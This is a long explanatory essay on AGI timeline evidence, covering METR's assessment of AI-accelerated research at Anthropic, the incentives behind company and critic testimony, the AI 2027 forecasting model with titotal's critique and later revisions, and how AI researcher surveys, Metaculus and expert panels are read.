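The most dramatic number in METR's assessment comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic employees. Those using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a more productive employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

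Such estimates were already high a year earlier. *wunan's shortform* discusses a November 2025 survey of heavy users at Anthropic, in which the median answer was a doubling of productivity and the mean was more than a tripling. One person replied, "I basically just don't believe it", and cited METR's randomised trial from earlier that year.

In that trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI, which at the time mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts predicted cuts of nearly 40%. AI increased the programmers' time by 19%, though they still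 thought it had shortened it by 20%.

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, but the programmer would have believed it took 80. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, 12 times would become 8 times, still far above METR's estimate for the company. The trial is therefore a good reason not to take self-reports literally, but it can't explain most of the gap.

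In a February follow-up, METR (2026) puts the confidence interval for the original slowdown at 2% to 39% and says developers were probably benefiting more from AI by early 2026. The new data show some evidence of a speed-up, but METR considers them very weak evidence of its size. METR had cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to time any single task.

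Much of the remaining gap may come from which work people have in mind when they answer. Suppose AI makes half of someone's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other half. That person will finish everything in about 54% of the original time, an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2 times. An employee who thinks mainly about the work that AI has transformed could sincerely answer "12".

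Output figures have a similar problem. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used internal data to argue that AI was already accelerating AI development. It reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code as before. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be*, Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Techzine dismissed the evidence as anecdotal.

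A standard economic formula gives a rough idea of how large the overstatement might be. Suppose that coding and everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments and reading results, contribute equally:

research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half the new code is padding or tools that nobody needed, output rises by a factor of √4, or 2. These are guesses about how research works, but they show how an eightfold increase in code could come with a much smaller increase in useful research.

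Making researchers faster speeds up AI progress by a smaller amount. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of the work, experiments need computing power as well as people, and some progress comes from training larger models on more data.

Better survey questions would help. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work was. It also asked how much they would have to be paid to give up their AI tools. The answers are still self-reports, but they at least distinguish working faster from doing more valuable work.

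A new trial comparing the same researchers working with and without AI would help more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR would find such a trial extremely informative, but that it is hard to organise. The companies are best placed to run one. They would lose some research time by doing so, and the more AI helps, the more time they would lose.

### Who gains from being believed

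When METR's assessment came out, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest offering ever. Evidence that it was improving its models twice as fast could raise the share price, but it could also frighten investors who expect regulation, so the company's motive isn't simple. A few days before the assessment, Anthropic had told investors in a filing for the sale that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration.

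METR takes donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Losing that access would make its work harder, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. An organisation that studies dangers from AI may also get more attention when it finds some. METR's criticism of the August risk report suggests that it wasn't simply trying to please Anthropic.

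Sceptics have interests too. Holtz and Krier work for Anthropic's competitors, which might like investors to think that Anthropic's progress is mostly a matter of spending. *Iron Makes Iron* raises the concern that fear of self-improving AI will lead to bans on using AI to improve AI. Such bans would hurt OpenAI, where its author discloses that he works. Huang, whose company sells the chips used to develop AI, opposed Anthropic's call to slow that development down. Independent critics can also become known for their doubts and would be embarrassed to give them up. These interests don't make the sceptics wrong about compute, which is a question about spending and model scores.

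In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused people who predicted early AGI of something close to fraud. Her post *The AI Timelines Scam* describes an unnamed AI organisation that said AGI would probably come within 20 years, that many of its reasons were secret, and that revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague called the claim a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought he was probably right, and argued that predictions of early AGI bring in funding.

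Scott Alexander objected in the comments to using words like "scam" for honest people whose reasoning might be biased. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said this mattered only to people who had got their timelines from businesses. Most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits. He also said that believers in early AGI felt unable to speak openly for fear of being called alarmists, so each side thought the other had an unfair advantage. Another commenter asked which existing norms Taylor was accusing anyone of breaking.

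The discussion also covered a paper surveying AI researchers. The paper presented expert forecasts as useful for policy, although Katja Grace, one of its authors, had concluded that the answers were a poor guide to the future. A commenter complained that a hurried reader of the abstract could easily miss this. Readers could therefore come away too confident without anyone running a scam.

Taylor's example closely resembles McCandlish's defence of the redactions, since both involve secret evidence and the claim that publishing it would speed up AI. The main difference is that METR has seen Anthropic's evidence. The claim about AGI in Taylor's example was convenient and impossible to check when it was made, but it has turned out to be reasonable, since even many sceptics now expect AGI within 20 years.

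### When testimony should count for more

American courts sometimes accept second-hand testimony if the original statement was damaging to the person who made it, because people rarely invent things that hurt them. The same reasoning applies to claims about AGI. Suppose a company would announce a breakthrough 90% of the time if it had one and 60% of the time if it didn't. The announcement would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the company would admit to a serious weakness 30% of the time when the weakness was real and 3% of the time when it wasn't, the admission would have a ratio of 10.

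By this standard, Anthropic's concession that its figure of eight times as much code overstates its productivity gain deserves more weight than the figure itself. So does OpenAI's disclosure that its agents still failed at most research tasks lasting two hours or more. METR's complaint about the August risk report is also fairly strong evidence, because METR depends on Anthropic for access.

Warnings are harder to judge, because a statement that sounds damaging can also advertise a product. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He calls this a reluctant view. He may well be reluctant, but the forecast also suggests that his company is working on something extremely powerful. His use of public information is more helpful than his reluctance, because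 readers can check his reasons without having to trust him.

Amodei's call for the industry to slow down is ambiguous in the same way. A real slowdown could cost Anthropic a lot of money, so the call appears to go against the company's interest. But a company near the front might welcome a pause that kept its competitors behind it, and it gives up little by asking for one. Amodei published his essay on September 12, in the middle of METR's assessment, when Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate. His warning would be much stronger evidence if the company held back a finished model and lost customers because of it.

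## Checking a forecasting model: the case of AI 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project gave the assessment as the biggest reason for moving its forecast dates much earlier. By then the group had been publicly revising the model behind its scenario AI 2027 for a year and a half. Few forecasts of AGI come with code, stated inputs and a long record of criticism, so this one is a good case for learning how to check a model.

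The model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a narrower target than AGI. A company has one when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding work 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The agents don't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

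In the scenario, this happens early in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast. So the model only had to show that 2027 was plausible.

### The two methods

The first method extends METR's trend in time horizons until it reaches the task length a superhuman coder would need to handle. The table lists the main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets. Horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

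| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes (no range) | Same |
| Time to the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that doublings speed up, stay steady or slow down | 45%, 45%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
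| Lead of unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |

A computer picks a value for each input at random from its range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The calculation includes the assumption that AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The median date was August 2027 with Lifland's inputs and also fell in 2027 with Jurkovic's, although Lifland required a horizon 80 times as long.

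The second method, which Lifland trusted more, begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that software can score. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best people on it, then add the time needed to close seven gaps between that and doing the real job. The figures are median estimates in months, at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied their own inputs.

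| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or scores as feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

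The sums are only a rough guide, because the ranges are lopsided and the simulation speeds up progress as AI improves. The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's account of its forecast, endorses the method because it starts from data and lets people estimate each part separately. The five-year difference between Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's medians therefore comes from the inputs.

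Many of those inputs are guesses. For the feedback gap, Lifland multiplied several ranges together with help from a language model, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the answer because it seemed roughly right. The last gap allows for problems nobody has thought of. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this kind of forecast has a poor record, because people tend to find new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. *Comments on AI 2027* replies that it used to be more obvious that solving a benchmark would fall far short of AGI, but accepts the warning and mentions that people once thought chess required general intelligence.

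### A curve that reaches infinity

Both methods can use a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so a curve that starts in March 2025 reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028 and has no meaningful value after that.

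Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 months takes about ten doublings, and reaching Lifland's ten years takes about 16. The next table shows how many months it takes to reach each target if we change only the rate at which doublings speed up.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Jurkovic's horizon | Lifland's horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (steady doubling) | 45 | 73 | Never |
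| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

With steady doubling, the two forecasters' disagreement about the horizon puts their dates 28 months apart. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the gap is only eight months, which is why such different inputs gave such similar dates. The 10% figure matters much more. Changing it from 5% to 15% brings Lifland's date forward by almost two years, but the original model included no range for it.

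The assumption that AI speeds up research matters just as much. Without it, but with the allowances for cost, speed and unreleased models, the accelerating curve reaches Lifland's milestone around July 2028 and the steady one around July 2031. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the full calculation with his median inputs gave January 2027 and September 2028. Help from AI therefore brought the date forward by about a year and a half for the accelerating curve and almost three years for the steady one, so the steady, "exponential" version is less cautious than it may seem.

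### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the document it examined. The critique used the model's public code, and Lifland checked a draft for factual errors before publication.

One objection was that the starting horizon hardly affects the forecast. A Reddit user had replaced 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date, with a median of 2035. This is because, in the formula above, a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays Lifland's date on the accelerating curve by only eight months. Lifland answered that anyone who starts that low should also lower the chance that growth is already accelerating. That is reasonable, but the original model didn't make this adjustment, so users had to know to make it themselves.

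titotal also found the reasons for the curve weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this supported faster-than-exponential growth. But a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, and the authors withdrew the argument. They kept another, that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for language models, which have many more tutorials to learn from for short tasks than for long ones. Neither side had data that could settle it.

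The most useful test was to run the model backwards. The result implied that help from AI had made AI progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was 3% to 30%. The forecasters replied that they hadn't had time to look closely at this part of the model. In December they disclosed a bug in the code that handled it, which had moved the median date by about nine months. In one example, the program gave AI a speed-up of 3.06 times at the halfway point, when the intended formula gives 1.87. The faulty formula also made past progress slower than it would have been without any AI, which the intended formula can never do, so titotal had found a symptom of the bug six months earlier.

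Another objection was that the simulation didn't use the RE-Bench curve shown in the write-up. That curve was fitted to past scores and predicted that AI would reach the target score of 1.5 in 2026. The simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2. With a maximum of 1.4, it would never reach the target. The authors defended both judgements, since reference solutions already scored higher than an unconstrained fit would allow. They agreed that they should have made clear that the dates in the simulation were their own adjustments. titotal had wrongly accused them of leaving the dates out of the write-up, and later apologised.

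The authors had also published a graph of the accelerating trend that didn't come from the model. It spread on social media, and Scott Alexander called it AI 2027's prediction. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The first version of the graph also showed one AI system's time horizon at twice its measured length. Lifland compared the graph with the model's real simulations and agreed that it didn't represent them.

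titotal's broadest point was that METR's 11 data points could not choose between very different futures. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted them about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Fitting the past can therefore rule out a bad curve, but it can't show which of the remaining ones is right.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors in the model and agreed to fix most of them, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland's updated model put the chance at roughly 25% to 40%, and he thought it would stay above 10% even for someone certain that doublings don't speed up by themselves.

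That update had already moved the median dates later, by 18 months for the first method and 15 for the second. Lifland credits the changes to suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The largest change was to allow for diminishing returns, meaning each further improvement in software takes more research than the last. The criticisms weakened the case for the model's dates more than the case that 2027 was possible. But the model added little support for that possibility, because a model with this many adjustable inputs can make a wide range of dates look possible.

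### Whether a flawed model is better than none

Lifland and Kokotajlo called their model the least bad one available. They argued that publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and let others improve on them. The critique is good evidence for this, since nobody could have found those faults in a private hunch. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic replied that a bad quantitative model is often worse than none, because it gives an impression of rigour that a plain opinion doesn't. Another commenter blamed readers, who in his experience ignore a dozen caveats and then accuse the modellers of claiming to be rigorous.

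Kokotajlo recalls that the team first set the story in 2027 because that was his median, based on general arguments and a crude early version of the second method. The published model came later and helped move his median to 2028. Lifland estimates that the model got about 5% as much effort as the story, and that almost none of the story's many reviewers looked at it. So the model served mostly as a check on a view the team already held. That is a legitimate use, but many readers thought the team had derived the story from the model.

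A prominent disclaimer would have prevented much of this. Lifland hesitated to add one because he feared outsiders would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he admitted this reasoning might be motivated. In December 2025, eight months after publication, he and his coauthors added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

A published model is better than the same person's hidden guess because other people can correct it, but it isn't obviously better than an open guess with a wide range. In April 2025 Lifland's own estimate was 2030, while his preferred model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected an even harder milestone in 2027, which makes the model's date look more accurate than his own, though still too late.

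People also disagreed about how good a model should be before anyone acts on it. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons to trust it or a successful test against existing data, as in physics, and objected to people basing life decisions on anything less. A defender answered that doing nothing is also a bet, that AI forecasting may never be as rigorous as physics, and that the decisions, such as saving less for a few years, were mostly modest hedges. This defence works for someone who already has other reasons to see a reasonable probability that AGI will arrive soon, but it doesn't make the model's dates more reliable.

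In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised titotal's critique for its detail and for giving the forecasters a chance to respond, but objected to its tone. He pointed out that titotal had dismissed the forecast without examining it, and did so only after a video about it had attracted millions of views. He concluded that authors who want peer review must first earn it by attracting an audience. A commenter replied that a journal would have arranged the same scrutiny before publication.

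Some of the argument was about the word "bad" in the critique's title. Mowshowitz saw it as an attempt to lower the forecast's status. One commenter called his objection a double standard, since AI 2027 had used a gripping story and a publicity campaign to raise its own status. Another said the title would have been better if it had called the graphs made up and unjustified, because readers can check that. This is good advice for critics, even though such a title would have been harsher. The title had no bearing on whether the code contained a bug, and AI 2027's decision to pay for corrections helped the discussion more than politeness would have.

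It is reasonable to check a forecast more thoroughly when it will reach a wider audience. A forum post can be rough, but before a team goes on a publicity tour for its forecast, someone outside the team should run the code and confirm that it produced the graphs.

### Five revisions

After the May 2025 update, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts four more times. The table gives the two main forecasters' median dates.

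| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the group replaced the model. With Lifland's median inputs and an accelerating trend, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that milestone. Three other changes added about a year each: slower growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and revised estimates of the inputs. Only about seven months came from AI progressing more slowly than the old inputs implied. So the original early date came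 mostly from how the group had built the model.

At the same time, AI Futures Project published a list of what would change Kokotajlo's mind. He would expect AGI sooner if benchmark trends continued at the same pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that the benchmark trend was still fast and that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold a year. They moved their dates earlier, as he had said he would. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required, though nothing on the list had suggested he might.

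In August the authors added two new inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now preferred to use *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

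Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling every five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The weak point is the estimate of present uplift. Anthropic's staff survey gave an average of 4, which brings the date forward to September 2027. METR's trial of programmers gave between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, which puts the date between May 2029 and the spring of 2030. The formula is clearer than the old one, but disagreement about present productivity still shifts the date by more than two years.

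The third input was AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a footnote acknowledging that the authors may have been subconsciously biased when they chose the values, although they tried not to look at the results first. All three inputs also feed into the same model, so the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks.

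The authors also estimated, earlier in 2026, that events were moving at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. An author replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. In August the authors raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%, though it still depends on which measures they count.

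### The surprise in November

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median forecast had previously been around 2030.

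Using METR's headline figure of twice the old pace, the authors calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive.

The forecasters then discarded every simulation that didn't match the new figure. In the rest, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Discarding simulations like this is a standard way to use new evidence, but it assumes that the model's structure is right and only its inputs were off. If the structure is wrong, the few remaining simulations may match the figure for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for explanations of the failure but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027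 to mid-2028. Some of these used Anthropic's own charts or its staff's estimates, so they aren't independent checks.

Evidence this surprising should reduce trust in the model as well as change its dates. If a rival model had given the same speed-up a 20% chance, the evidence would favour the rival by at least five to one. Someone who had trusted the two models equally should then give the AI Futures Project's model at most a one in six chance of being the better one.

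A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asked how much the group's estimates would swing with each new data point, and whether a big swing could come without warning. Such a swing was possible. In August, Lifland gave only a 10% chance to an automated coder by June 2027. Suppose he also gave a 15% chance to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. To raise that to 50%, he would need evidence that was nearly six times as likely to appear if the milestone was coming by then as if it wasn't.

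METR's report might be that strong, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic redacted parts of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that the report "is missing too much". At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2 times, which is much less surprising. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI also grew far more slowly than AI 2027 predicted.

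In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but months late. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The AI 2027 model does rule out some outcomes, since it made a definite prediction about the pace of research that now looks wrong. The forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions, which people defending a fixed conclusion rarely do. But their judgement affects the final dates more than the model's apparent precision suggests, because they choose the thresholds, weight the inputs, and adjust the output afterwards. The record so far supports treating their dates as the considered opinions of well-informed people who use a model to keep those opinions consistent.

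Anyone can put the same questions to the next model of this kind:

- How far does the date move when each input changes, especially an input with no range? Scott Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes, found that it was close on spending and the price of computing. It went wrong mainly by assuming that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%.
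- Does the model fit the past, both when someone runs it backwards and when it has to predict last year's results from older data?
- Has anyone outside the team run the code and reproduced the published graphs?
- What observation, by what date, would count against the forecast? For November's forecast, it would be a leading company that still needs human researchers in January 2028. The authors should say now what would count as a deliberate slowdown, because otherwise almost any delay could excuse a miss.

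## Reading surveys, forecasting platforms and markets

The AI Futures Project's dates are the opinions of a few people, who could all be making the same mistake. Surveys, forecasting platforms and financial markets pool the opinions of many more. Their dates still range from the early 2030s to the end of the century, partly because they draw on different people and cover different events.

### Tasks, occupations and a 69-year gap

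Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey in autumn 2023. They wrote to researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 15% replied. The 2047 date comes from 1,714 respondents who estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2116 date comes from 774 who estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

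The two dates should be nearly the same, because a machine that can do every task in a job can do the job. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some may have overlooked that instruction.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. One possible cause is the order of the questions. People asked about all occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Another possible cause is that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

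A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. Half the respondents saw a list of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave a probability for each. The other half saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a year for each. On the tasks question, respondents given years put the 50% point 34 years away, around 2057, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away, around 2040. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey's figure of 2047 gives them equal weight.

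Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. That year is also not the view of a typical respondent. If half the respondents were certain that AGI would come in 2030 and the other half were certain of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for seventy years, though nobody would expect AGI between those dates.

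The choice of average matters even more in the poll from 2012 and 2013 that Dilmegani miscounted. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for the same answers. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a few very late choices raised the mean.

The 2040 median also depends on who replied. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups, and three had medians between 2048 and 2050. People who had attended conferences on AGI had a median of 2040. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies because 65% of them answered, compared with 10% of the Greek AI researchers polled. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts in AI.

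### Old opinions in new papers

The 2023 survey came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025. Anyone who cites it as a 2025 paper is citing opinions that were two years old by then, formed when GPT-4 was still new.

The next survey in the series has the same problem. AI Impacts conducted it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 50% date for machines that can do every task moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for every occupation from 2116 to 2098. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It warns that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew names from.

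In the AI Impacts surveys, the 50% date was 45 years away in 2016, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The wait fell by 27 years in eight years, which doesn't fit the familiar complaint that AGI always seems to be about 20 years away. Sarma and colleagues mention evidence for that pattern, but it comes from a small set of past predictions.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and their forecast for when it could automate every occupation moved 48 years earlier. But their forecasts for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it seems to have changed what researchers thought about AGI much more than what they expected AI to do next. This is a reason to treat the 13-year shift as partly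 a change of mood.

### Whether current methods are enough

Sceptics cite the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence more than any other. Voss reports that 76% of its 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means using more computing power and data with much the same methods.

The finding is about one route to AGI. It doesn't give a date or show how likely respondents thought it was that researchers would find a better one. The meaning of "current approaches" also shifts over time, because companies keep changing their methods as well as scaling them. A researcher could have given the sceptical answer in 2025 and still have expected AGI by 2030.

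A newer survey shows that some researchers do combine these views. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. It also reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Those three groups total 66%, so at least 18% of the sample must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is here or will arrive within five years.

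The Cybernews survey is the most recent but the smallest. Even with a random sample, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The survey still supports the modest conclusion that believing current methods won't produce AGI is different from believing AGI is far away.

### What has to happen on Metaculus

Forecasting platforms don't go out of date in the same way, because people can change their forecasts at any time. When writers say that Metaculus expects AGI in a certain year, they usually mean the question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which a user called Anthony posted in January 2020. About 1,800 people have made forecasts. The answer is the date on which someone publicly announces a single system that can do all of the following:

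- pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, in which human judges ask difficult questions to try to expose it
- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, when connected to a suitable robot
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions called MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try

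The system must also be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its answers or describe its progress on the car. A separate Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI has easier conditions, including a text-based Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. Articles sometimes report the easier question's date as the date for AGI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* bases its headline on the easier question, though it goes on to explain the harder one.

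The usual objection is that a system could meet all these conditions without being AGI. Longterm Wiki summarises the worry that such a system might be too poor at acting on its own to replace human workers. A Manifold market on this objection, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator wouldn't feel comfortable calling a system that met the conditions AGI. Only seven people had traded, and the creator decides the result, so the price is little more than a few people's guess about one person's opinion.

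The conditions can also be too strict. A system that did every office job better than people would still fail if no robot could build the car. Current models do so well on exam questions and programming problems that the forecast probably now depends mostly on the robot task and the Turing test, and on when someone runs them.

The forecast was about 2070 in 2020 and mid-2057 in 2022, then fell to October 2031 within a year. By late October 2025 it was June 2033, with the middle half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. On March 15, 2026, it was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the question. That forecast predates the year's major mathematical proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it is a poor guide to what forecasters think in December.

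Manifold's version of the question uses the same conditions but has given a later date, around 2036. Some of the difference may arise because Metaculus reports a median, while Manifold reports a mean, or expected value, which a small chance of a very late date can raise by several years. The two dates could therefore differ even if both groups of forecasters held the same beliefs.

Forecasters on both platforms also have little to gain from being right about something so distant. The Metaculus question can stay open until 2200. Sarma and colleagues note that on real-money markets, a bet on a distant event ties up the bettor's money until the question is settled, and that a wealthy trader with a stake in AI could move the price if the market has few participants.

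### A panel that forecasts its own vote

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to combine the advantages of surveys and platforms by asking the same people new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the project, which surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. The project also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

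Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest AGI forecast, made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median arrival date, assuming it does, was 2050. Combining the two answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%) and only a 20% chance by 2039. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people, but a headline that says experts expect AGI by 2050 overstates their confidence.

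The question is also when more than half the panel will vote that AGI exists under the institute's definition. This avoids the need for a test that captures AGI, which is a problem for Metaculus. But a panelist who expects AGI in 2035 should answer 2040 if they think the others will take five years to acknowledge it.

A forecast of how a panel will vote is easy to misreport as the probability of an event. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. But the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. They would answer 23% if they saw a 23% chance of progress that everyone would call rapid, or if they were sure of a borderline result that about a quarter of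 the panel would call rapid. After a critic pointed this out in November 2025, the institute corrected the report.

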